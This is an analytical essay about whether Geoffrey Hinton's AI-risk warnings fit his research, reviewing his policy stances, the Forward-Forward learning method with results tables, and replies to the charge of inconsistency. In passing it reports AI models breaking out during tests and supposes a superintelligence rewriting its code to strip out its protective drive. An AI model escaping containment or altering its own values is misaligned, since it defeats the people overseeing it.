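A superintelligent system might be able to rewrite its own code and remove its maternal instinct. Hinton answered in 2025 that most AI mothers would not want to, because they would not want people to die. This reasoning is sound and follows from the subgoal argument, since a system that acts to achieve its goals has a reason to keep them, whether they are good or bad. But it works only if developers get the instinct right to begin with, and Hinton has not explained how they would. By October 2026 he sounded less sure. At the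 Starmus festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that surpass people and change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

Hinton made his strongest request in October 2025, two months after the Ai4 speech, when he and Yoshua Bengio, his other Turing co-winner, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Most AI research could have continued, because the ban applied to only one kind of system.

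### Slowing down

Kennedy reported on 20 November 2026 that Hinton was in what she called the "slow it down, fast" camp. He had held that position for at least two months. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Hinton told ABC Radio that the warning was sensible. He said nobody knew whether people could control systems more intelligent than themselves, and it would be foolish to build them before solving that problem.

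On 16 September, Hinton briefed US senators at a private, bipartisan meeting. Senator Bernie Sanders had called it to discuss AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The other scheduled speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act.

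Hinton later said the senators most liked the idea of regulating AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, while AI companies mostly release a model and then deal with what goes wrong. Hinton came away slightly more optimistic about politics, though he noted that senators who attend such a briefing are already worried, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an account of a later interview on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Hinton had signed a call for a similar ban, but his part in the briefing doesn't show that he supports the bill.

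In October he joined about 400 scientists from 34 countries in signing an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. They wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. An international body would set the containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. Six big technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House a month earlier, but the scientists thought voluntary promises were not enough. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that models breaking out during tests had prompted it. The letter covers how companies test and contain dangerous models, and would not restrict other AI research.

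Hinton has therefore moved from "it can't be stopped" to "slow it down", but he still holds the first view. In the October interview he repeated that AI won't stop, and added that people shouldn't refuse to use it because of the risks. He hasn't become much more negative about the technology either. Booth (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton said in November 2026 that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing it, which is close to what he had told Rothman three years before.

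His view of what people can achieve seems to have changed. In 2023 he thought competition made restraint impossible. By September 2026 the head of a leading AI company was asking for a slowdown, and rivals including OpenAI had backed the idea. Hinton called that better than nothing but not good enough, and wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models. He has also warned that AI could cause a large-scale incident this year or next, such as a temporary failure of financial or power systems. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’* reports his warning that serious regulation may not come until such an incident happens.

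Hinton's positions are not entirely consistent. Ten days after backing Amodei's slowdown, he said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its point was "not to stop people developing things". Perhaps he wants companies to set the pace and regulators to set the direction, but a ban on superintelligence would clearly act as a brake.

### What the charge may fairly assume

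No good evidence shows that Hinton has ever said the world is ending. He came closest in May 2023, when he called it "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, but he offered this as the worst case. Even in November 2026, when he told Kennedy there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, he added that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

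Hinton wants more safety research, which is also AI research, and he values what AI can do for medicine. He doesn't appear to have said that AI research as such should stop, so critics can't accuse him of the simplest kind of hypocrisy, telling everybody else to stop while carrying on himself.

Since May 2023 Hinton has held that the risk of extinction deserves the world's attention, and since October 2025 that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe. Better learning methods could bring superintelligence closer, so someone who wants it banned until it is safe has a reason not to develop such methods. That reason is much weaker for the work he did before 2023. According to Field, Hinton admitted in Toronto that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people.

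Hinton still does some research, though he said in 2025 that he was a bit old for it. In the October 2026 interview reported by 虎嗅网, he said he had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes. The same work used to take him about a week.

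## The research in question: Forward-Forward and the work around it

The research that critics cite against Hinton is mostly older than his warnings. The main example is Forward-Forward, a learning method he presented in late 2022, about five months before he left Google. His paper's subtitle was "Some Preliminary Investigations". Other researchers have since repeated his tests, changed the method and tried to explain its weaknesses, so there is now fairly good evidence of what it can do.

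### How the method works

Backpropagation measures the error in a network's final output and sends it back through every layer. In Forward-Forward, each layer has its own objective, which is to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. The network runs forward twice, once on each kind of data, and every layer adjusts its weights without a signal from the layers after it.

Hinton's name for the strength of a layer's response is goodness. It is the sum of the squares of the layer's activities, an activity being the number that a unit puts out:

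G = a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²

The layer turns this into a probability that the data are real, using the squeezing function from the backpropagation example:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G − T)))

T is a threshold, and when G equals T the probability is one half. According to *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (Gandhi, Gala and colleagues, 2023), which repeated part of Hinton's work, he set T to the number of units in the layer.

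A layer might have two units and T = 2. Units in these networks usually pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so an activity can exceed 1.

- Activities of 1 and 2 give G = 1 + 4 = 5, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 0.95.
- Activities of 0.5 and 1 give G = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and p = 1/(1 + e^(0.75)), or about 0.32.

Whether these are good answers depends on where the data came from. Ortiz Torres, Lange and Raulf (2025), in *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, give the penalty that training tries to reduce. It is ln(1 + e^(T − G)) for real data and ln(1 + e^(G − T)) for false data. The slope of the penalty tells each weight which way to move:

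- On real data, Δw = ε × (1 − p) × 2a × x.
- On false data, Δw = −ε × p × 2a × x.

Here x is the value coming in through the connection, a is the activity of the unit it leads to, and ε is the step size.

Suppose that a single input of 1 feeds both units and the step size is 0.1. If a real image produces activities of 0.5 and 1, p is 0.32, so the layer wrongly judges the image to be probably false. The two weights then rise by 0.068 and 0.136, which raises p to 0.40 when the same image is presented again. If a false image produces activities of 1 and 2, the weights fall by 0.19 and 0.38, and p drops from 0.95 to 0.78. If a real image had produced those activities, the layer would have been nearly right already, and the weights would have risen by only about 0.01 and 0.02.

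Forward-Forward still uses some calculus, but only within each layer. The computer therefore doesn't have to store every layer's activities for a backward pass, which saves memory. An engineer can also put a component between two layers without knowing its mathematics, whereas backpropagation requires the slope of everything it passes through.

### False data and normalisation

The usual test is MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits with a black border. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Adamson, 2025) describes how Hinton's method uses the first ten pixels of that border to stand for the ten digits. The programmer makes a real example from a picture of a 7 by lighting up the pixel for 7, and a false one by lighting up a different pixel instead, such as the one for 3.

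Because the picture is the same both times, a layer can only tell the two apart by learning which labels go with which pictures. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025) points out that a network that can do this has in effect learned to read digits. To classify a new picture, the programmer can run it through the network ten times, once with each label, and choose the label with the highest total goodness. A quicker method is to train a small extra classifier on the layers' activities.

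If the first layer already responds strongly to real data, the second can get a high score just by passing on large numbers, without learning anything new. To prevent this, the network normalises each layer's activities, dividing them by the length of the layer's activity vector, before the next layer receives them.

In the example above, activities of 1 and 2 have a length of √5, or about 2.24, and dividing by that length gives 0.45 and 0.89. Activities of 0.5 and 1 have a length of about 1.12 and also become 0.45 and 0.89. One layer's probability that the data were real was 95 percent in the first case and 32 percent in the second, but the next layer receives the same numbers in both. It can use only the relative sizes of the activities, which in a real network would usually differ between the two cases.

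Normalising has a drawback that Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *HCL-FF*, call the decoupling dilemma. Training acts on the overall size of the activities, but normalisation then removes that size and passes on a pattern that training has not directly shaped. They tested DeeperForward, an earlier variant with 17 layers, by fitting a simple classifier to its last layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right 84.5 percent of the time before normalisation and 76.9 percent after.

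Hinton's choices of the sum of squares and the normalisation were educated guesses. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) notes that neither had been derived from theory, and that researchers looking for better measures of goodness had mostly relied on trial and error.

### The brain and mortal computation

Hinton gave two main reasons for wanting such a method. One was the question of how the brain learns. Gandhi and colleagues summarise his objection to backpropagation as a lack of convincing evidence that the cortex sends error signals backwards or stores its activity for a later backward pass. To learn from a stream of events by the standard method, the brain would also have to stop every so often and work backwards through what had just happened. Forward-Forward does not need backward error signals, stored activity or these interruptions.

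As a theory of the brain, Forward-Forward removes one implausible step but adds another, because it needs false data. Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025) say in *Mono-Forward* that there is little evidence that living things generate deliberately mislabelled examples.

His other reason was to save energy. Digital chips do exact arithmetic, so any two running the same program get the same result. An analog chip can represent a number as a voltage and multiply by letting current flow through a component, which takes much less power, but no two analog chips behave exactly alike. Backpropagation requires perfect knowledge of the forward calculation, which nobody has for a chip with its own small faults. Forward-Forward only requires the chip to run forwards and adjust itself.

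The weights it learns then suit the faults of that one chip and are of little use on any other, which makes this a case of mortal computation. Another machine can still acquire the knowledge, for example by learning to imitate the first chip's answers, but that is much slower than copying a file.

Jaiswal and colleagues explain that even if an analog chip handles the forward pass, backpropagation needs the activities stored in memory. This requires converting them to digital form, which takes up most of the chip's area and power. Their version of Forward-Forward uses units that switch on or off at random, with a probability that depends on their input. Devices made from unstable magnets could do this using little energy. The researchers estimate that such hardware would use about a tenth of the energy of standard training, but they calculated this from first principles and ran their tests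 on ordinary graphics chips.

Gandhi and colleagues describe the hoped-for benefit as "much larger networks" trained with much less power. That would be a gain in capabilities by any definition. But mortal machines could not pool what they learn as digital ones do, and Hinton fears AI could overtake humans largely because digital machines have that ability. Success in this research might therefore have both reduced AI's power use and removed one of its dangers. The aims Gandhi and colleagues report are understanding the brain and saving power, so the possible safety benefit isn't evidence of a safety motive.

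### Results on small tasks

Forward-Forward comes close to backpropagation on easy tasks. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in three studies. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. The IMDb task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

| Study | Task | Version | Forward-Forward error (%) | Backpropagation error (%) |
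|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | MNIST | Original | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | IMDb | Original | 15.14 | 15.3 |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | Original | 2.65 | 1.31 |
| Gong and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | Original | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| Gong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Original | 51.3 | 41.1 |
| Gong and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Original | Training failed | 68.2 |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | HCL-FF | 8.3 | 6.0 |
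| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | HCL-FF | 29.9 | 23.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | HCL-FF | 51.5 | 35.6 |

Forward-Forward's tie with backpropagation on film reviews is less impressive than it looks. Gandhi and colleagues first turned each word into numbers with Word2Vec, an existing tool that had already learned which words are used alike, so Forward-Forward only had to sort the reviews into two categories. Forward-Forward also took twice as many passes through the data as backpropagation, and three times as many on MNIST.

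The original method is also hard to tune. Ortiz Torres and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center used it on MNIST and got error rates between 4.4 and 8 percent, several times what Gandhi and colleagues achieved. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, a bad choice of threshold alone could add up to 8 percentage points to the error.

Ortiz Torres and colleagues modified Forward-Forward and cut the error on CIFAR-10 from between 39 and 48 percent to about 18. Most of the gain came from dividing each layer's units into groups, one for each class, and training the group for the correct class to respond most strongly. They also trained layers in short blocks. Their smallest network, with 164,706 parameters and a 24 percent error rate, might be good enough for a low-power device on an aircraft or spacecraft.

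Yao and colleagues also use one group per class. Their early layers only have to sort pictures into broad families of similar classes, and later layers make finer distinctions. A further training objective makes the normalised activities more alike for pictures of the same class. In May 2026 this gave the best results of any Forward-Forward method they compared, but a network of the same size trained by backpropagation still did better.

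These improved versions differ greatly from Hinton's. Using one group of units per class removes the need for false data and, with it, the second forward pass. Jaiswal and colleagues remark that this makes the name "Forward-Forward" something of a misnomer. The best results in the table are therefore evidence for learning layer by layer, but only weak evidence for the method Hinton published.

### Why it falls behind as networks grow

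The tasks so far are tiny by today's AI standards. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) trained language models of five sizes, each on about 20 words or word pieces per parameter. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model chooses between, so lower is better. The last column shows results for a related method that gives each layer its own small classifier instead of a goodness score.

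| Parameters | Backpropagation | Forward-Forward | Classifier in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 516 | 166 |
| 16 million | 68 | 313 | 84 |
| 30 million | 48 | 275 | 64 |
| 51 million | 39 | 256 | 54 |
| 124 million | 28 | 258 | 42 |

Forward-Forward does nearly four times worse than backpropagation at the smallest model size and nine times worse at the largest. It doesn't improve between the two largest sizes, even though the larger model is trained on more than twice as much text. Even the largest model is only about as big as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

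Wu and colleagues give two explanations. First, each layer learns from the output of the layer before it, so every layer after the first is trained on inputs that keep changing. In a toy model with up to 16 layers, the error fell quickly and then levelled off well above the best possible value. Second, the layers' representations of different inputs grow more alike with depth, which leaves the later layers little difference to work with. Backpropagation corrects this. If the fifth layer represents two pictures the same way but they need different answers, backpropagation uses the error at the output to adjust that layer to separate them.

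Their proofs depend on assumptions that may not hold throughout a long training run, and they don't establish whether the plateau is unavoidable in theory. In Adamson's experiments with networks of up to 32 layers, however, the deeper layers improved later than the shallow ones, as they would if each layer could improve only after the layers below it had stabilized.

Gong and colleagues attributed more of the problem to the goodness score. In networks with two hidden layers, they kept Hinton's goodness objective but let error signals travel back through the whole network. If learning layer by layer were the main problem, this should have closed most of the gap with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, it closed between 15 and 48 percent of the gap in two sets of runs. When they dropped goodness and gave each layer an ordinary classifier, the error fell to 41.7 percent, within a percentage point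 of backpropagation's.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on a network with 12 layers, where the same change closed 79 percent of the gap. The error fell from 47 percent with each layer trained on its own to 21 percent with signals flowing through all 12, against 14 percent for backpropagation. Other differences between the networks may explain part of the disagreement between the two results, but depth probably explains most of it, because 12 layers need coordination that two can largely do without. The language model results are consistent with this. The version with a classifier in each layer does far better than Forward-Forward but falls further behind backpropagation as the models grow.

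No leading AI system is known to use Forward-Forward. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so one might use it, but the published results give them little reason to try it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of how neural networks learn, finds that the largest demonstrated systems still rely on backpropagation and its close relatives. It adds that today's chips favour the calculations backpropagation needs, so rival methods start at a disadvantage.

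Faster chips alone would probably not close the gap between Forward-Forward and backpropagation, because larger networks and more text helped backpropagation much more in tests by Wu and colleagues. Forward-Forward could still conceivably succeed with the right hardware, which took 26 years to arrive for backpropagation.

By the end of 2026, Forward-Forward had done little or nothing to bring superintelligence closer. That counts in Hinton's favour when judging the harm the work did, but much less when judging the risk he took, because in 2022 nobody knew how the method would turn out and he hoped it would work.

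### What he published before and after May 2023

Hinton presented Forward-Forward at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that ran from late November into December 2022, and the paper came out in December. Gandhi and colleagues date the work to November, while Gong and colleagues date it to December. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the conference.

The fullest dated list of Hinton's work is *Geoffrey E. Hinton* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. The table shows everything on it that he first released in 2022 or later, plus one older paper published in a journal in 2023. The journal entry for the 2023 policy paper comes from his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024).

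| First released | Work | Subject | Journal or conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | *How to Represent Part-Whole Hierarchies in a Neural Network* | Network design | *Neural Computation*, 2023 |
| May 2022 | *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* | Medicine | — |
| June 2022 | *A Unified Sequence Interface for Vision Tasks* | Computer vision | NeurIPS 2022 |
| August 2022 | *Analog Bits* | Generating images and other data | ICLR 2023 |
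| October 2022 | *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* | Learning method | ICLR 2023 |
| October 2022 | *A Generalist Framework for Panoptic Segmentation* | Computer vision | ICCV 2023 |
| October 2022 | *Gaussian-Bernoulli RBMs Without Tears* | Training a type of Boltzmann machine | — |
| November 2022 | *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* | Network design | — |
| December 2022 | *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* | Language models | EMNLP 2022 |
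| December 2022 | *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* | Learning method | — |
| October 2023 | *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* | Risk and policy | *Science*, 2024 |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report* | Risk and policy | — |
| October and November 2025 | Two updates to that report | Risk and policy | — |

Hinton's four technical papers published in 2023 had all been online since 2022 or earlier, including one presented at a conference that October, months after he began warning the public. The only new work dblp lists under his name after May 2023 is on risk and policy.

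Patents could mislead in the same way. Hinton's Google Scholar profile lists two US patent applications dated 2025, one on learning from images and one on generating data. Their titles match papers from 2020 and 2022, so they cover old research.

Records like these have gaps. In August 2026, the newest scientific publications listed on Hinton's University of Toronto page were from 2022, though his curriculum vitae includes papers from 2023 and 2024. Private experiments wouldn't appear in any of these records. Still, he has been one of the most closely watched scientists in the world since May 2023, so a new learning method with his name on it would have been hard to miss.

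Hinton's public speaking has also turned to AI risk. According to his curriculum vitae, he has made "many television appearances warning about the various risks of AI" since early 2023. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* describes lectures on the subject in Toronto and Cambridge, and a 46-minute video in which he urged young researchers to go into AI safety.

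Two earlier papers on the longer list contributed far more than Forward-Forward to the systems Hinton fears. He co-wrote one on layer normalisation in 2016 and one on a mixture-of-experts layer in 2017. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, and the language models behind today's chatbots use it or something close to it. A mixture-of-experts network uses only some of its parts for each word, so it can be very large and still need relatively little computation. Many of the biggest models now work this way. But Hinton published both papers at least five years before his warnings, when by his own account he thought machines smarter than people were decades away.

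The period that matters most for the charge is therefore short. In the second half of 2022, Hinton released two new learning methods that avoid ordinary backpropagation, and that December his name was also on a paper about language models. He said in Cambridge that he changed his mind in early 2023, which would put all of this work before the change. One press account dates his doubts about language models to 2022, in which case some of the work may overlap with them.

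### Giving up research

In the interview with Zhao published on 30 December 2025, Hinton said his mission was now "not doing further research" but warning people. He has also stopped taking students. He gave his age as the reason for both, not the danger of the research, so his retirement isn't proof that he acted on his fears.

He has not stopped altogether, either. In 2026 he experimented with GPT and a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm. When Zhao asked what he would do as a young researcher today, he recommended AI safety. He then said that, purely out of intellectual curiosity, it would be exciting to look for another idea as big as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The interview came out two months after he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

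## The charge of inconsistency and the replies

Long before Hinton warned of extinction, people were asking him why he worked on something dangerous. In 2015, after giving the keynote speech at an AI conference at the Royal Society in London, he talked to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to "terrorize people". Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

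It is hard to say who first turned that question into the charge of inconsistency. Some comments from May 2023, when Hinton's departure from Google became public, come close, but they concern his whole career and don't mention Forward-Forward. Journalists have mostly settled for irony. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, calls him "a walking paradox" because the work that made him famous now worries him, and compares him to Oppenheimer and to Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. But an inventor who comes to fear his invention isn't contradicting himself. To show that Hinton is inconsistent, a critic needs four premises:

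1. Hinton believes that AI may well take control from people or kill them all.
2. Better learning methods make AI more capable and so bring that danger closer.
3. Hinton went on looking for better learning methods while he believed this.
4. Someone who believed this would stop, or at least ought to.

The conclusion depends on which half of the last premise the critic uses. If a believer *would* stop, Hinton doesn't really believe his warning. If a believer *ought* to stop, he may be sincere but have acted wrongly. Someone could also reject the last premise and draw the more comforting conclusion that, since Hinton understood the risk better than almost anyone and carried on, people must be able to live with it.

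A critic can't consistently hold all of these views. If Hinton never believed the warning, he didn't knowingly endanger anybody, and if he was right to continue his research, he doesn't deserve blame for it.

### Whether Hinton believes his own warning

No named critic seems to have argued in print that Hinton's research proves him insincere, but the argument has some appeal. If an engineer keeps adding floors to a building he says may collapse, the tenants will wonder whether he means it.

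The obvious reply is that Hinton did the research before he began to worry about extinction. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, in May 2023 that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat before". In a late 2023 profile in Toronto Life, *Rage Against the Machine*, he says he had assumed the brain would stay ahead of AI "last year, and the year before that, and the 48 years before that". If that is accurate, he published Forward-Forward before he held the belief it supposedly contradicts.

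Critics who cite Hinton's research as proof that he doesn't believe his warning overlook that the research helped convince him of it. According to Toronto Life, his alarm began when he tried to cut AI's energy use by making it work more like a brain. His brain-like systems used less power but performed worse, and he concluded that digital systems were better at learning.

Defenders also point out that Hinton stopped doing research and started warning about AI. Toronto Life writes that once he had decided AI might push humanity to the brink, he "couldn't just carry on with his work". Hinton gave Lazarus more mundane reasons, saying that at 75 he was finding technical work harder, that his praise for Google would be more credible from outside, and that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself. He again did not give the danger of the research as a reason, so his retirement is weak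 evidence of sincerity.

Hinton's distress and the risk to his reputation are slightly better evidence that he believes his warning. He told Lazarus that he had been unable to sleep for months. Aaron Brindle, who had handled his dealings with the media at Google, advised him that joining the doomsayers could overshadow everything else he had achieved. Hinton told Toronto Life that he didn't care about his legacy. He had also acted on his principles before, when, according to Lazarus, he left a job in the United States over government funding of AI.

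A sceptic can point to Toronto Life's report that Hinton was "clearly" having fun as a celebrity, and that he tried out paid speaking by accepting the offer with the highest fee, which took him to Las Vegas. But a person can enjoy giving a warning that he believes. Hinton said of the danger, "I haven't absorbed it emotionally," and on the day of that interview he was looking forward to staining his deck. Most people treat their own deaths in much the same way, making plans for the weekend without doubting that they will die.

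Another defence is that a 10 to 20 percent risk of extinction means humanity will probably survive, so someone who accepts that estimate has every reason to go on working, saving and fixing the house. This is a good reply to anyone who expects Hinton to live as if he had a year left, but a poor answer to the charge about his research, because people can have a reason not to contribute to a disaster even if they think it unlikely.

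Hinton has also sometimes sounded much gloomier than those figures suggest. When Lazarus pressed him for a number in May 2023, he said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on should say 50 percent. That is a rule for dealing with ignorance rather than an estimate based on evidence, but it is far above 20 percent. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) describes a lecture he gave by video in January 2024 to a class at the University of Chicago. He told the students that he had timed his life perfectly, having been born just after the Second World War, and "now I'm going to die before the end". They laughed, and he was presumably joking in part, but Galchen thought he seemed certain that things would soon go terribly wrong.

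Hinton has not left the AI business entirely, either. In June 2024 he came out in support of CuspAI, a start-up that promises to use AI for carbon capture (Hogg, 2024, *The 'Godfather of AI' quit Google a year ago*). This is not damning, because he has not told everyone to stop working on AI. He has always said that AI will do a great deal of good in particular fields, and an AI tool for carbon capture is a long way from a general learning method.

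The argument that Hinton's warnings are insincere is weak. It depends on his having believed in the danger while he was doing the research, and there is little evidence that he did. It also depends on the assumption that people act on their beliefs, which they often don't, particularly when the work is absorbing and the harm is distant and shared with everyone else.

### Whether he knew enough to stop

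Critics can accuse Hinton of acting wrongly without calling him insincere, and the commentator Binoy Kampmark (2023) at least came close to doing so. Two weeks after Hinton left Google, Kampmark wrote that Hinton's philosophical dilemmas were "far from sophisticated" and that he was unlikely to lose sleep over whatever "Frankenstein role" he had played in creating the monster. Hinton said he was already losing sleep, though over the danger rather than his part in it.

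The conversation with Bostrom is better evidence for this accusation than anything his critics wrote in 2023. In *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a May 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter linked to the article and added that Hinton "seems to be more responsible now". In December 2025 Hinton told Zhao that he "wasn't very aware of the risks" while he was helping to develop AI and thought it would be mainly good. But in 2015 he had told Bostrom that governments would use AI for terror. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he said that "there is not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and made an exception for a mother and her baby. He used almost the same argument, with the same exception, when he warned of extinction eight years later.

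So Hinton knew the argument that people could lose control of AI at least seven years before Forward-Forward, but he didn't think it was urgent. He told Bostrom that he didn't expect AI to be achieved before 2070. That makes his conduct easier to understand, but it isn't a complete defence, because a danger that arrives in 2070 would still threaten the people alive then. "Ignored", the word he used with Lazarus, is more accurate than "wasn't very aware", because he had already heard of the danger.

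His defenders reply that he was trying to understand the brain. In an online discussion of his talk on mortal computation, one commenter wrote that Hinton, as far as they could tell, was driven mainly by neuroscience and built intelligent machines as models of the brain. But the commenter also explained why this defense might not be enough: they feared that brain-like chips could soon exceed human intelligence per watt, and saw that as a guide to when people might lose their power to machines.

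Hinton's description of the project supports both the fear and the defence. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, quotes him on the mortal computation chips he worked on in his last few years at Google. "If you could do it, it would be amazing," he said. Power use would fall from a megawatt to 30 watts. He said that by giving up machines whose knowledge can outlive them, we would get "something far more important, which is energy efficiency".

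The electricity that runs one system today would therefore run about 33,000 of these machines. Each would have to "go to school", as Hinton put it, because they could not pool what they learned, but having so many cheap machines would still be a very large gain in capability. Hinton openly wanted this efficiency. The claim that he was only studying the brain leaves out that he was also trying to build something useful. When he talked about it, he became enthusiastic again and promoted it, even in the year of his warnings.

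### "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have"

Hinton's best-known defence is replaceability, the claim that if he had not done the work, someone else soon would have. He told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with this "normal excuse", and he called it "the standard excuse" to Lazarus. Both phrases suggest he knew that it sounded like an excuse. By December 2025 he was estimating the difference his work had made, telling Zhao that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two", and that he therefore didn't feel very guilty.

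Hinton's excuse that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't drew sharp criticism in 2023. One commenter in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* wrote that Hinton is one of the few people who "definitely does not get to say" it. Joshua Gans, an economist, explained that few others "took a thirty-year bet on neural networks" and turned out to be right when everyone else was wrong. The excuse works for someone who is one of many doing the same work, but for most of Hinton's career few others were doing it.

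Hinton told Zhao that twenty or forty years ago, perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on ideas like his, which allows a rough check. If those hundred had contributed equally for 40 years and progress had depended only on them, then without one of them the other 99 would have needed 40 × 100/99 years, or about 40.4. That is a delay of 21 weeks. For the delay to be only a week or two, the field would have needed between 1,000 and 2,000 equal contributors, and Hinton contributed more than the average researcher.

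But progress also depended on faster computers. According to Rothman, Hinton worked out in his head that the best machines of 2023 could do in less than a second what a fast research computer would have done running from 1985 to 2023. If everyone was waiting for faster computers, losing one scientist in the 1990s might have made little difference to what happened in 2012. Other people had found versions of backpropagation independently, and in 2011, a year before AlexNet, a Swiss group won a contest to recognise traffic signs with neural networks trained on graphics cards.

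Somebody would therefore have shown before long that large neural networks worked. The length of the delay is a guess, but months or a few years seems more likely than a week or two, because few computer vision researchers were using neural networks before AlexNet. Hinton also taught and recruited people who went on to do important work, and his teaching would have been harder to replace than his results.

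A delay of that size may matter by his own standards. He told Zhao that AI is arriving faster than expected and that people may not have enough time to work out how to live with it. If so, an extra year would have been worth having, provided somebody used it for safety research.

The replaceability argument also has a moral weakness, even when the estimate is right. Being replaceable reduces the harm that one person's choice adds, but it doesn't settle whether that person shares responsibility for what the group did. When ten soldiers in a firing squad shoot at the same moment, each can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died even without his bullet. If that excused each of them, nobody would be responsible for killing the prisoner. Similarly, each of the hundred researchers might have been replaceable while the hundred together were not.

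Hinton at least applies the argument to praise as well as blame. He told Zhao that crediting one person with a development in science is nearly always "nonsense", with a few exceptions such as Newton and Einstein. He would be much easier to attack if he accepted credit for the breakthrough but called himself replaceable whenever the danger came up.

The excuse that someone else would have done the work fits some of Hinton's research better than the rest. It is weakest for the decades when neural networks were unpopular, though he had little reason then to expect harm soon. It is much stronger for the December 2022 paper on language models that carried his name, because many people were working on the subject. Few others were likely to publish the Forward-Forward method, but Hinton doesn't need the excuse there because the method has had so little effect on the systems he fears.

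Hinton was far less replaceable when he started warning people about AI than he had been as a researcher. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that the warning was a "thunderclap", because people rarely see someone change sides, let alone the most influential person in the field. If Hinton is right that others could have done his research, he could do more good by speaking out than by quietly leaving the laboratory. His research gave his warnings authority, but he can't use this to justify the research, because he didn't do it in order to be believed later.

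### Two kinds of regret

Hinton's statements about regret seem to conflict. Prakash (2023) wrote in the headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton regretted his life's work, though Hinton had told the *New York Times* only that a part of him did. Within days, Lazarus quoted him as saying, "I don't really have regrets." Later that year, according to Rothman, he sent a journalist a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien" and called it "a song for you".

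The distinction Hinton drew for Zhao in 2025 helps make sense of this. He said he had no guilty regret, which people feel when they did something they knew at the time was wrong. Regret in hindsight is for a choice that seemed right and turned out badly. He said he did "regret a bit" that AI was coming so fast, but that with the same knowledge he would do the same again. He had similarly told Lazarus that working on AI was "a wise decision at the time" because the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant and uncertain.

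The distinction is sound, but it leaves out negligence. A driver who hits a cyclist because he didn't check his mirror didn't know he was doing wrong, so he has no guilty regret in Hinton's sense. It would still be odd for him to say that he would do the same again with the same knowledge, since his ignorance was the result of not looking. Hinton's case after the conversation with Bostrom looks a little like this, because he had seen the argument for danger, put the date at 2070 or later, and chosen not to think much about it.

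In his defence, looking harder might not have improved Hinton's forecast. Most experts also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, and in 2015 there was little anyone could have measured to prove them wrong. It is fairer to criticise him for treating "not soon" as a reason not to think about the problem than for sharing their bad forecast.

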